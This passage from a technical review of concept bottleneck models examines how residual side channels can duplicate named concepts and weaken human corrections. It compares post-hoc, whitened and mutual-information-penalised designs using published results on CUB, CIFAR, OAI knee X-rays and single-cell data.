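Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe hard concepts as an ad hoc limit on how much information a concept can carry, but that limit doesn't stop the residual from duplicating a concept. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, also rounded their concepts to 0 or 1, but trained the task predictor on predicted concepts. Their models still relied heavily on the residual, in some cases even when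 the concepts were sufficient for the task. Correcting concepts became more effective once training penalised that reliance.

Hard latent variables may help a little, though. Each entry of z is zero or one, so a copy of a concept has the same range as the original and can't gain influence by taking larger values, whereas a free neuron in the earlier hybrids could.

The autoregressive part makes corrections more effective by letting one correction fix several concepts. In tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the autoregressive model gained more from corrections than a plain hard bottleneck did, but the two models were also trained differently, because the plain model's task predictor had learned from predicted concepts. The original experiment is better controlled, since both of its hard models trained on true concepts, and the autoregressive one still had the better curve. However, the models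 with and without a side channel were all autoregressive, so this feature can explain why all their curves rose steeply, but not by itself why adding a side channel made so little difference.

The size of z explains less than it seems to. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits, and 100 latent variables can hold up to 100, so z had ample room to encode the species. A CUB model trained on one group has about four named concepts on average, or about 25 latent variables per concept. That is more than the 15 free neurons per concept in the hybrids of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which barely responded to corrections. With half of the groups, there are fewer than two latent variables per concept. Having more latent variables per concept could be why corrections were weaker with very few groups, though those models also had fewer concepts to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the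 model of Havasi and colleagues, together with small hybrids, as evidence that leakage need not make corrections ineffective.

Training on true concepts is the most convincing explanation. The earlier hybrids used true values only a quarter of the time, so a named concept and its copy in the residual usually agreed. When the task predictor always trains on true values, the named concept is right whenever the two disagree, so training can shift weight towards it. In this model, z could improve the training objective only by providing useful information that the true concepts lack.

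Vandenhirtz and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. The autoregressive model matched or beat their own model only when users had corrected nearly all the concepts, and they attribute its advantage there to training on true concepts. But their experiment had no residual. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a task predictor on true concepts alongside a residual, and still thought duplication enough of a risk to test three ways of reducing it. Training on true concepts also doesn't include mixtures of true and predicted concepts, which are the predictor's input when a user corrects only a few. Verghese and colleagues later found that training on fully corrected concepts does not reliably prevent such partial corrections from doing harm.

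The hospital data probably made the result look stronger than it would elsewhere. The vital signs don't determine the concepts, so the true values contain information that no residual computed from those signs can copy. A residual that copied the predicted concepts would often disagree with the true ones during training, so training strongly favors a predictor that relies on the named concepts. Corrections then add information that the input lacked. The complete overlap of the hospital curves is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the input reveals the concepts almost perfectly. CUB is a harder test in this respect because models there predict about 95% of individual concepts correctly, and the curves differed on CUB.

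### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues also proposed a score for how much of the available information about the answer the concepts contain:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

C runs from 0, when the concepts are irrelevant to the answer, to 1, when the input adds no information about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, C is about 0.65 (4.3 bits out of 6.6).

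Estimating the score requires a small extra network that predicts z from the true concepts alone. The numerator uses the model's predictions with this z, and the denominator uses its predictions with the z drawn from the image. If the two sets of predictions are equally good, C is 1. In the experiments, C rose to 1 as the models received more concept groups. On CUB, it reached 1 before the accuracy from true concepts peaked. Some concepts, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help identify the bird but are not visible in the photograph. Adding them makes the true concepts more informative without changing how much the photograph can add.

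Havasi and colleagues also read the score as a measure of how much the model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object to this use with an example. Suppose the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, z is a single number computed from the same information, and a linear task predictor puts all its weight on z and none on the named concepts. C equals 1 because z can be recovered from the concepts, yet correcting the concepts doesn't change the prediction.

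The objection is right about reliance, but it doesn't invalidate the original definition, because I(y; c) / I(y; c, x) describes the data and doesn't depend on how a model uses its inputs. Debot and Marra's own measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score, is how often the prediction stays the same when z no longer depends on the input.

The same problem affects another test of the side channel. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the z from the image with the z that the small network predicted from the concepts, accuracy fell to that of a model without a side channel. They concluded that the side channel contains precisely the information missing from the concepts. The drop shows that z contains some of that information, but z could also duplicate the named concepts. The network could recreate those duplicates, so they wouldn't change the drop in accuracy.

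## Adding a residual predictor to a frozen network

The hybrids described so far learned their named concepts and their residual in the same training run, so training could shift weight from one to the other. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) instead starts with a trained network. It freezes the network, fits the named concepts on top, and then fits a residual to whatever the concepts didn't explain. Each concept's weight is fixed before the residual is fitted, so a copy of the concept in the residual can't take any of that weight. A large residual can still outweigh a correction to a concept.

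### Concepts as directions

A trained image network turns each picture into an embedding e, a list of numbers that its last layer normally uses to choose a class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues look for a direction in this space for each named concept. For stripes, they take 50 pictures with stripes and 50 without, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction v at right angles to the boundary represents the concept, and a picture's score for it is

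ĉᵢ = (e · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖².

The example pictures can come from another dataset, so the task's own training images need no concept labels. CLIP, a network that maps images and text into one space, removes the need for example pictures because its embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction. On CUB, an ordinary bottleneck built on the same frozen network needed about 20 times as many concept annotations to reach a similar accuracy.

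The task predictor f is linear and minimises

E[L(f(ĉ), y)] + (λ / NK) Ω(f), with Ω(f) = α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂².

L is the classification loss, N the number of concepts, K the number of classes and w the weights of f. With α = 0.99, the penalty falls almost entirely on the absolute size of the weights. This pushes many of them to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. The result is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, or PCBM.

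The hybrid form, PCBM-h, adds a second linear predictor r, which takes the whole embedding and gives each class a score. The concept directions and f stay fixed while r minimises

E[L(f(ĉ) + r(e), y)].

The residual here is the entire embedding, and it affects the answer only by addition. Removing r gives back the original PCBM exactly.

### What the residual recovers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared both models with the original network. COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes, and the task is to recognise 20 objects that often appear alongside some other object. HAM10000 and ISIC contain photographs of skin lesions, which the models classify as benign or malignant using eight concepts.

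| Dataset | Measure | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, concepts from text | accuracy | 88.8% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, concepts from text | accuracy | 70.1% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| COCO-Stuff | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| COCO-Stuff, concepts from text | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
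| CUB | accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000 | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The residual closes most of the gap everywhere, but this says less about the concepts than it seems to. Both parts of PCBM-h are linear functions of the same embedding, so for each class the total is u · e plus a constant, where

u = w₁v₁/‖v₁‖² + … + w_N v_N/‖v_N‖² + w_r.

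The residual's weights w_r can take any value, so u can too. Whatever weights the concepts have, adding r can produce the best linear classifier on the embedding, even if the concept directions are meaningless. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original model" in the table is itself a linear classifier on the embedding, so PCBM-h should come close to its performance by construction. Only a mild penalty on the weights of r favours a small residual. Only the PCBM column measures how useful the concepts are.

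Yuksekgonul and colleagues also checked whether r overrides the concepts. On both CIFAR datasets, PCBM and PCBM-h usually agreed when the PCBM was confident, and r changed answers mainly where the PCBM was likely to be wrong. But adding r raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, so it must have changed at least 16% of the answers there. They also checked only predictions made without correcting any concepts. They accept that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that later work limit it explicitly.

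### What addition does to a correction

Suppose a user changes the concept scores from ĉ to c′. The total score moves by

[f(c′) + r(e)] − [f(ĉ) + r(e)] = f(c′) − f(ĉ).

Correcting a concept doesn't change the embedding e, so the residual r(e) cancels when the total before the correction is subtracted from the total after it. The shift is therefore the same size with or without r, but r changes the starting total. If the model answers yes when the total is above zero, a correction flips the decision only when the shift has the opposite sign to f(ĉ) + r(e) and is larger in magnitude.

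Suppose the concepts contribute +0.5 to the score, and the correction shifts that by −1.5. Without a residual, the score falls from +0.5 to −1.0 and the answer changes from yes to no. With a residual of +2, the score falls from +2.5 to +1.0 and the answer is still yes.

For this concept part and this correction, the decision flips whenever r is between −0.5 and +1. Above +1, the residual blocks the correction. Below −0.5, the answer was already no, so the correction doesn't change it. Both cases flatten an intervention curve, but only the first is a problem for the user. A residual can also make a correction more effective. If the concept part is +2, a shift of −1.5 isn't enough to flip the decision on its own, but it is enough when r is −1. The same rule holds with many classes if the total is replaced by the gap between two classes' scores.

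Measuring the same correction by loss can give a quite different result. If the true answer is no, a score of s has a loss of log(1 + eˢ) under the usual log loss. In the first example, the correction lowers the plain model's loss by 0.66, from 0.97 to 0.31. It lowers the hybrid's loss by 1.27, from 2.58 to 1.31, but the hybrid's answer is still wrong. The intervenability formula of Laguna and colleagues averages such reductions, so with log loss it could give a higher score to the model whose decision the user failed to change.

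Another possible problem is that r trains alongside predicted concepts and can learn to compensate for their mistakes. For example, the concept part of a knee model might often miss a bone spur worth one arthritis grade. If r can detect these X-rays from the embedding, it adds the missing grade. A user who then corrects the bone spur concept adds the grade a second time, and a correct prediction of 2 becomes 3.

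### Editing the model instead of one prediction

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested changes to the weights of f, which alter the model's answers for every image, rather than corrections to single images. They used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. In one scenario, every training picture of a table also contains a dog, while the test pictures show tables with cats. A model can learn from the training pictures to treat a dog as evidence for a table. The edit sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scales up the remaining weights to compensate.

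In a second experiment, 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning chose which concepts to remove. For each of nine scenarios, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, without knowing which correlation was misleading. They removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds.

| Who chose the concepts | Model | Before edit | After edit | Gain from retraining on test-like images |
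|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, who knew the misleading concept | PCBM | 65.6% | 75.0% | 20.2 points |
| | PCBM-h | 65.7% | 71.3% | 19.0 points |
| Volunteers | PCBM | 62.0% | 71.9% | 20.4 points |
| | PCBM-h | 64.2% | 73.6% | 22.4 points |

The edits also improved PCBM-h, but in the first experiment its gain was only about 60% of the plain model's. The paper suggests that r may still hold information about the dog after f has lost it. However, the plain model gained more in only six of the ten scenarios, and the hybrid gained more in three. With 50 test images per class, a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

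When volunteers removed the concepts, almost all of the gain remained. The experiments can't show why, because the volunteers also removed several concepts instead of one, and their models used concept directions from text. On CIFAR-100, the residual had nine points of accuracy to recover with text concepts, instead of 16. A residual that has less accuracy to recover may also contain less of the misleading concept.

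### Correcting single cases

In 2024, Laguna and colleagues tested corrections to individual cases. They added a linear residual predictor to post-hoc bottlenecks and compared the intervention curves with and without it on synthetic data, AwA2 and two chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Over ten runs, the residual slightly improved prediction and had no significant effect on the steepness of the curves.

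That fits the algebra, since each correction shifts the scores by the same amount in both models. But the researchers chose experiments in which plain post-hoc bottlenecks had responded poorly to corrections, so a residual had little improvement to reduce. The test shows that a residual does not fix a weak response to corrections, but it does not show whether a residual would weaken a strong one. AwA2 may be an exception, because the researchers report in their main results that post-hoc bottlenecks are highly responsive on that dataset. They also measured how well the scores rank cases, which can improve without changing any individual decision.

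The plain models probably respond poorly to corrections because of the order of training. On the synthetic data with incomplete concepts, corrections made the post-hoc bottleneck worse, and Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage. The task predictor f trains first and alone, so it can learn to depend on leaked information that a correction erases. A residual could have kept that information through corrections, as the free neurons did in the jet-engine hybrid, but f is already frozen by the time the residual is added.

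Laguna and colleagues prefer another way to correct an existing network, in which no separate residual stays behind. They train a small probe q to predict the concepts from the embedding. When a user supplies concept values c′, they search for a new embedding e′ that minimises

λL_C(q(e′), c′) + d(e, e′),

where d is the distance between the old and new embeddings. The later layers then compute the answer from e′. On the chest X-rays, this did nothing useful for an ordinary network at first. After the researchers fine-tuned the later layers on such edited embeddings, corrections became more effective than in a standard concept bottleneck or either post-hoc model.

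A frozen bottleneck can also become more responsive to corrections without a residual. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna et al., 2025) adds a small module that predicts how the concepts vary together, without retraining the whole model. Corrections worked much better than in the standard bottleneck.

### Giving the concepts the first turn in every batch

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same additive form with a much narrower residual. Res-CBM learns a small set of unnamed directions in CLIP's embedding space, and the residual predictor receives only the scores along those directions. Ten directions were enough for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100.

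Each batch of training images goes through the model twice:

1. In the first pass, the model predicts the answer from the named concepts alone, and training updates only the concept part.
2. In the second pass, the model adds the residual's scores. Training now updates the unnamed directions and their weights, while the concept part stays fixed.

The first pass ignores the residual, and the named directions stay fixed at this stage, so the concept part should end up the same as in a model with no residual. The residual only improves on what the concept part can predict alone. This keeps the residual from predicting what the named concepts could, but it shares a weakness with PCBM-h, which is that the concept part can still use leaked information in its soft scores.

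Shang and colleagues then turn the unnamed directions into concepts one at a time, by removing a residual direction and adding a new direction to the concept part. A loss term pulls the new direction towards its nearest neighbours in a large bank of candidate words, while the task loss keeps it useful for the task. On one dataset, this produced the concept "nectar", which helped to tell honeybees from dragonflies, and on another "rough", which separated hawthorns from peaches. When no unnamed directions remain, the model is a plain bottleneck again.

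The final model reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.6% and 66.8% for PCBM-h. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, the new concepts raised accuracy only from 59.9% to 62.4%, below the 65.1% reached by a bottleneck with human labels.

The main experiments did not include corrections, and the new names may not fully describe what the directions encode. The direction called "nectar" is a learned vector that lies near some candidate words. Its score may carry other information that helps the task, so a user who corrects "nectar" could change that information too. In that case, the design would have moved leakage from the residual into a named concept.

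### Later designs on frozen networks

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) writes each CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings plus a remainder, which corresponds to the error term of a sparse dictionary. It drops the remainder and predicts the answer from the sum. Average accuracy across 11 datasets was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the full embedding and 83.4% for Res-CBM.

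A large enough set of concepts can make a residual almost unnecessary for accuracy. But Shang and colleagues point out that a bottleneck loses no information if it has as many independent concepts as the embedding has dimensions, because one can reconstruct the embedding from the scores. Gong and colleagues select concepts to cover as much of the embedding space as possible. Using only a few concepts per image limits how much information passes through, but some of the accuracy may still come from the exact values of the scores rather than the properties they name.

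*Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025) returns to training both parts together. One linear classifier receives scores for fixed concepts written by a language model and for learned vectors, in equal numbers by default. With ten concepts per class, average accuracy on ten datasets was 84.3% with only fixed concepts and 87.1% with only learned vectors, so the task did not need the fixed concepts. The main experiments measured accuracy and how well descriptions of the learned vectors matched the images, but not the effect of correcting concepts.

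*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) adds a residual branch after deployment, when new images differ from the training data. The new images have no labels, so the branch trains on labels predicted by other classifiers built on the same network. On bird photographs with changed backgrounds, the full method raised a PCBM's accuracy from 32.0% to 60.7%. Most of that gain may not be due to the residual, because adjusting the weights of the existing concepts worked about as well as the full method under this kind of change, and sometimes better.

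Both designs penalise overlap between learned and named directions, but they use different formulas. Choi and colleagues minimise the average cosine between the two sets. A cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, so their penalty is lowest for a vector that points away from the named concepts. But a vector directly opposite "stripes" carries the same information as the stripes score, with the sign reversed. Liu and colleagues take the absolute value of each cosine, so their penalty is lowest at a right angle.

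Even a residual perpendicular to the concept directions can duplicate information about the concepts. If the striped animals in a dataset nearly always stand in grass, their embeddings can have high scores along both a "stripes" direction and a perpendicular "grass" direction. A residual that contains only the grass score would then help to predict stripes.

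## Decorrelation, whitening and mutual-information penalties

A designer can train a residual's values to carry little or no information about the named concepts, instead of setting the residual's directions at right angles to them.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed correlations between the concepts and a residual in a network that controls robots playing tag. The robots are defenders that tag attackers to stop them from reaching a goal. The network first predicts concepts, such as whether an opponent is close enough to tag and which opponent to chase. In one version, the residual replaces the concepts for the opponents' positions and orientations. The researchers still expected a larger residual to make the network rely less on the concepts and respond less to corrections, but they left a full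 test of this to later work.

Zabounidis and colleagues ran that test on photographs and knee X-rays. They compared an ordinary residual with residuals separated from the concepts by whitening, a covariance penalty or a mutual-information penalty.

All their models use "semi-independent" training, in which the task predictor receives the true concepts and the residual. The task loss trains only the predictor and the residual, while the concept layer learns from concept labels alone. At test time, predicted concepts replace the true ones. Because the task loss doesn't train the concept layer, it can't add extra information to the concept scores, so any leakage the tests find should come from the residual. Havasi and colleagues also trained their task predictor on true concepts, so the ordinary residual in this comparison shows how much such training achieves without a penalty.

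### Removing correlation

Whitening changes the outputs directly. It puts the concept and residual outputs for an image into one vector x and computes

x′ = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ(x − μ).

μ holds the average of each output over a batch of images, and D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix. The formula subtracts the averages, rotates the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates back. Each output then has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.

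For example, suppose a concept c and a residual unit r both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Whitening turns them into

c′ = 1.49c − 0.75r and r′ = 1.49r − 0.75c.

The new residual no longer correlates with the new concept output, but that concept output now contains some of the residual. With several concepts, whitening also removes real correlations between them, such as the one between black wings and a black beak.

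The models use iterative normalisation, which approximates the whitening formula in a chosen number of steps. Two steps remove only part of the correlation, but more steps can make training less stable.

The covariance penalty adds a term to the loss instead. For a batch of b images, the matrix (1/b)CᵀR has a row for each concept and a column for each residual unit, and each entry is the average product of the two. The penalty is

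L = Σ (Cov_CR)ᵢⱼ², summed over i ≠ j.

The printed formula skips the entries where i = j, though they are as relevant as any others. Since i counts concepts and j counts residual units, entry (1, 1) compares the first concept with the first residual unit. Skipping these entries would make sense for the covariance matrix of a single set of outputs, where they are variances. If the code follows the formula, each residual unit could copy the concept with the same number, and the penalty would rise only to the extent that the concepts correlate with one another. The formula also doesn't subtract the averages, so it measures covariance only if the concept outputs or the residual outputs average zero.

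*Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that subtracts the averages and includes every entry. Another weakness of covariance is that it shrinks with the residual's values, so a network could lower the penalty by making those values tiny and compensating with large weights in the next layer. Andersson and colleagues say they prevent near-zero residuals with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but it isn't obvious why this would stop the positive values from becoming small.

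### Why zero correlation is not enough

Suppose a concept c is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the residual is r = c². The average of c is 0, and the average of c × r = c³ is also 0, so their covariance is zero. But c determines r, so their mutual information equals the uncertainty in r. Since r is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise,

I(c; r) = −(2/3)log₂(2/3) − (1/3)log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

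Identifying c takes 1.58 bits, so a residual that has no correlation with c supplies more than half of that information.

The same problem can arise with yes-or-no concepts, such as the superclasses of CIFAR-100. Suppose the residual has a different vector for each of the 100 classes, and the five vectors within each superclass average to zero. The residual then has zero covariance with every concept, but it still identifies the class, and therefore the superclass. If all the vectors have the same length, even a linear task predictor can read the class from the residual, because each vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other vector.

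### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information would detect both kinds of duplication, but it is hard to calculate when there are many continuous outputs. Zabounidis and colleagues estimate it with CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound), a 2020 method that has two losses and uses an extra model, q(r | c), to predict the probability of a residual from the concepts.

The first trains q to predict the residual from the concepts of the same image:

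L_variational = −E_matched[log q(r | c)].

The second estimates the mutual information, and the main network trains to reduce it:

L_MI = E_matched[log q(r | c)] − E_mixed[log q(r | c)].

Matched pairs combine the concepts and residual of the same image, while mixed pairs combine the concepts of one image with the residual of another. If the concepts help to predict the residual, q gives matched pairs a higher probability and the penalty is positive. If the concepts and residual are independent, matched and mixed pairs have the same distribution and the penalty is zero.

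For example, suppose a concept is a fair coin flip and a yes-or-no residual agrees with it 90% of the time. With a perfect q, the average log probability is −0.47 bits for matched pairs and −1.74 for mixed pairs, so the penalty is 1.27 bits. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. The penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information and can be loose, but both are zero when the concept and the residual are independent.

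The guarantee depends on q being accurate. If q ignored the concepts, it would give matched and mixed pairs the same average score, and the penalty would be zero even if the residual were an exact copy of them.

### Testing what the predictor uses

Zabounidis and colleagues argue that a measure of dependence isn't enough to judge a model, since nobody knows how low it has to be to prevent leakage on a given dataset. They therefore change the inputs of the task predictor and measure its accuracy in three tests:

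- **True concepts:** They replace the predicted concepts with the correct ones, as a user would when correcting everything.
- **Random concepts:** They replace an image's concepts with those predicted for another image chosen at random.
- **Random residuals:** They replace the residual with arbitrary values.

If the concept set is complete and the predictor uses only the concepts, true concepts should give the same accuracy as in a plain bottleneck. Random concepts should reduce accuracy to about chance, and random residuals should make no difference.

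If the concept set is incomplete, randomizing the residual should reduce accuracy, because the predictor depends on information that the concepts lack. The effect of randomizing the concepts depends on how the residual encodes that information. If the residual encodes only that a class is the "third of five" in its superclass, randomizing the superclass should reduce accuracy almost to chance.

### When the concepts are complete

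The table gives average accuracy over three runs on two datasets with complete or nearly complete concept sets.

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| | Ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| | Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| | Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
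| | Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| OAI | No residual | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| | Ordinary residual | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| | Covariance penalty | 72% | 82% | 56% | 57% |
| | Whitening | 71% | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

On CUB, random concepts reduce the accuracy of the model with an ordinary residual only from 79% to 75%, so for most birds the residual is enough to get the right answer even when the concepts are wrong. An intervention curve would still make the model look as if it uses its concepts well, because true concepts raise its accuracy to 93%.

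Both results are possible because correcting concepts can fix many close cases even when the residual determines most answers. Suppose true concepts add 2 to the score of the right species, and random concepts add 2 to the score of a wrong one. If the residual puts the right species ahead by 5, the predictor is right with either true or random concepts. If the residual puts the right species behind by 1, true concepts fix the answer.

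The drop in accuracy when random concepts replace the true ones gives a minimum for how often the concepts matter. With the ordinary residual, at least 18% of the birds go from correctly to incorrectly classified (93% minus 75%). The minimum is 77% with the mutual-information penalty and 97% without a residual. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty both reach 96% accuracy with true concepts, so testing only with true concepts would not show the difference between them.

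Training on true concepts may explain why corrections helped Havasi and colleagues' model, but the CUB result shows that such training doesn't prevent heavy reliance on the residual.

On OAI, replacing the concepts with random ones lowers the accuracy of both the whitened model and the model with the mutual-information penalty to the level of the plain bottleneck. Replacing the residual with a random one lowers accuracy from 71% to 56% with whitening, but only from 67% to 66% with the mutual-information penalty. The whitened model therefore needs both the concepts and the residual, while the other model hardly uses its residual.

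Before concepts are corrected, the mutual-information penalty lowers accuracy by three points on CUB and five on OAI compared with the ordinary residual. This is probably because the penalty discourages the residual from duplicating concept information, which helped when the model predicted a concept wrongly.

On OAI, the penalised model is two points worse than a plain bottleneck, both before correction and with true concepts. On CUB, it is one point better before correction but three points worse with true concepts. When the named concepts already cover the task, a plain bottleneck looks at least as good as one with a penalised residual.

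### When information is missing

The benefit is much clearer on CIFAR-100, where the superclasses leave five possible answers.

| Model | Uncorrected | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

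The mutual-information penalty nearly doubles the accuracy gain from substituting true concepts, from 12 points to 23. With random concepts, accuracy falls to 8%, close to the 5% expected if the residual encoded only the position within a superclass, since a random superclass is right one time in 20. The penalised residual therefore seems to carry mostly information missing from the concepts. This fits Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that an incomplete concept set needs some leakage, since the penalty removed much of the residual's duplication of the concepts without lowering uncorrected accuracy.

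Whitening and the covariance penalty made almost no difference to the random-concept test. One would expect this if the residual identified each class while averaging out within each superclass, but the experiment doesn't show that the networks learned this code. Whitening also reduced the benefit of true concepts.

CIFAR-100 is a favourable case for independence. Every superclass has five equally common classes, so a residual can encode the class as a number from one to five without revealing the superclass. In other datasets, the missing property may be strongly related to the named ones. An independent residual can still help, but its meaning may have to change with the concepts, just as "third of five" means a different class in each superclass. If a concept is wrong, the predictor will then decode the residual incorrectly as well.

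### The size of the residual

Zabounidis and colleagues trained models with residuals of up to 64 units. On CUB and OAI, accuracy with true concepts fell steadily as the residual grew, for both the ordinary residual and the covariance penalty. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty largely prevented this decline.

On CIFAR-100, the ordinary residual and the covariance penalty did best with about two residual units and got worse with more. With the mutual-information penalty, accuracy with true concepts kept rising as the residual grew. These results support Zabounidis and colleagues' conjecture about the tag game, but only for residuals without an effective penalty. A larger residual can hold more information that the concepts lack and more that duplicates them, and the penalty affects which of these the added units hold.

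They also checked whether measures of dependence could predict accuracy with true concepts. For CIFAR-100 residuals of 8 to 32 units, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation between models, while correlation explained at most 13%. Mutual information was also clearly the better predictor on OAI for residuals of eight units or more. On CUB, correlation was the better predictor for residuals of up to eight units, and the results for larger ones were mixed.

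These percentages are less certain than they look. Each comparison covers only four methods with three runs each, so one unusual method could produce much of the relationship. The same estimator also provides both the measure and one of the training penalties.

### Noisy concept labels

The penalty did worse on the version of CUB that keeps the original, often inconsistent labels for each photograph.

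| Model | Uncorrected | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 47% | 37% | 2% | – |
| Ordinary residual | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| Covariance penalty | 76% | 77% | 72% | 2% |
| Whitening | 77% | 79% | 74% | 2% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 73% | 75% | 54% | 5% |

The "true" concepts here are the crowdworkers' labels. Using them makes the plain bottleneck worse, probably because predicted scores average out some of the noise in individual labels. The models with residuals gain only one or two points from them. The random-concept test shows that the mutual-information penalty makes the predictor depend more on the concepts, but the penalty lowers accuracy both with and without true concepts.

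Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the other models mostly ignore the concepts, and that separating the residual does harm when the concepts are too noisy to use. They call such concepts "nonperformant", which they define as leaving a bottleneck close to random accuracy. The term doesn't quite fit, because the bottleneck identified 47% of the birds, while guessing would identify 0.5%. The labels contain useful information, but the penalty makes the predictor use them when the residual is a much better source.

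### A penalty for dependence that covariance misses

A newer penalty comes from work on models of gene activity in cells. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model of Andersson and colleagues, which splits a description of a cell's gene activity into named concepts and a residual. The model changes a concept, such as the tissue the cell comes from, and predicts the new gene activity. The residual should preserve what is specific to the donor.

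Traeuble and colleagues simulated cells from 150 donors and kept 20 donors out of training. In one simulation, moving a cell to the ileum, part of the small intestine, shifts gene activity by the same amount for every donor. In the other, each donor has its own signature on 150 genes, and the move triples the strength of that signature. The signatures average zero across donors, so the tissue has no covariance with the activity of these genes.

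If the residual stores the strength of the signature, a strong signature indicates that the cell probably came from the ileum. When the user changes the tissue to ileum, the residual still holds the old strength, so the predicted signature is too weak. For the edit to be correct, the residual has to store the donor's signature in a form that doesn't depend on tissue, and the decoder has to scale it to the tissue.

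They added the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion as a penalty. For every pair of cells in a batch, it measures how similar their concepts are and how similar their residuals are. It then subtracts the average similarities and compares the two sets of numbers. The penalty is high if cells with similar concepts also tend to have similar residuals. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a network can't reduce it by shrinking all the residual's values together.

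The next table shows results for three penalty weights in the simulation where the signature gets stronger. The score is the distance between the edited cells and the donor's real ileum cells, divided by the distance between a general population of ileum cells and the donor's cells. A score below 1 means the edited cells are closer to the donor's cells than the general population is.

| Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
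|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty alone fails at every weight, although it scores 0.09 or better when the tissue shifts all donors equally. Adding the kernel penalty works well at the two lower weights, but at a weight of 5 the combined penalty pushes the edited cells far from the real ones and also fails in the simpler simulation.

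On real cells from people with inflammatory bowel disease, the combined penalty scored 0.41, compared with 0.96 for covariance alone at the same weight. The best weight for the combined penalty was 10 on the real cells and 0.5 in the simulation, so it would need to be tuned again for a new dataset. The results come from single runs and measure the quality of edits rather than the effect of corrections on a classifier.

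Some recent information penalties target leakage into the concept representations themselves. Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the input that concept j's representation holds beyond the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, under their assumptions, this pulls the score towards one fixed value when the concept is true and towards the negative of that value when it is false. This can remove extra information from the concept's score, but the penalty doesn't apply to a separate residual, which could still duplicate the concept.

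### Independence and reliance

Debot and Marra argue that independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for low reliance on the residual, as measured by their Sidechannel Independence Score.

Independence isn't sufficient, because an independent residual can still supply information that the answer depends on, such as the position of a class within its superclass. For example, random residuals reduce the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 model with the mutual-information penalty from 60% to 11%. When the concept set is incomplete, however, the model has a residual so that it can rely on it for some of this information.

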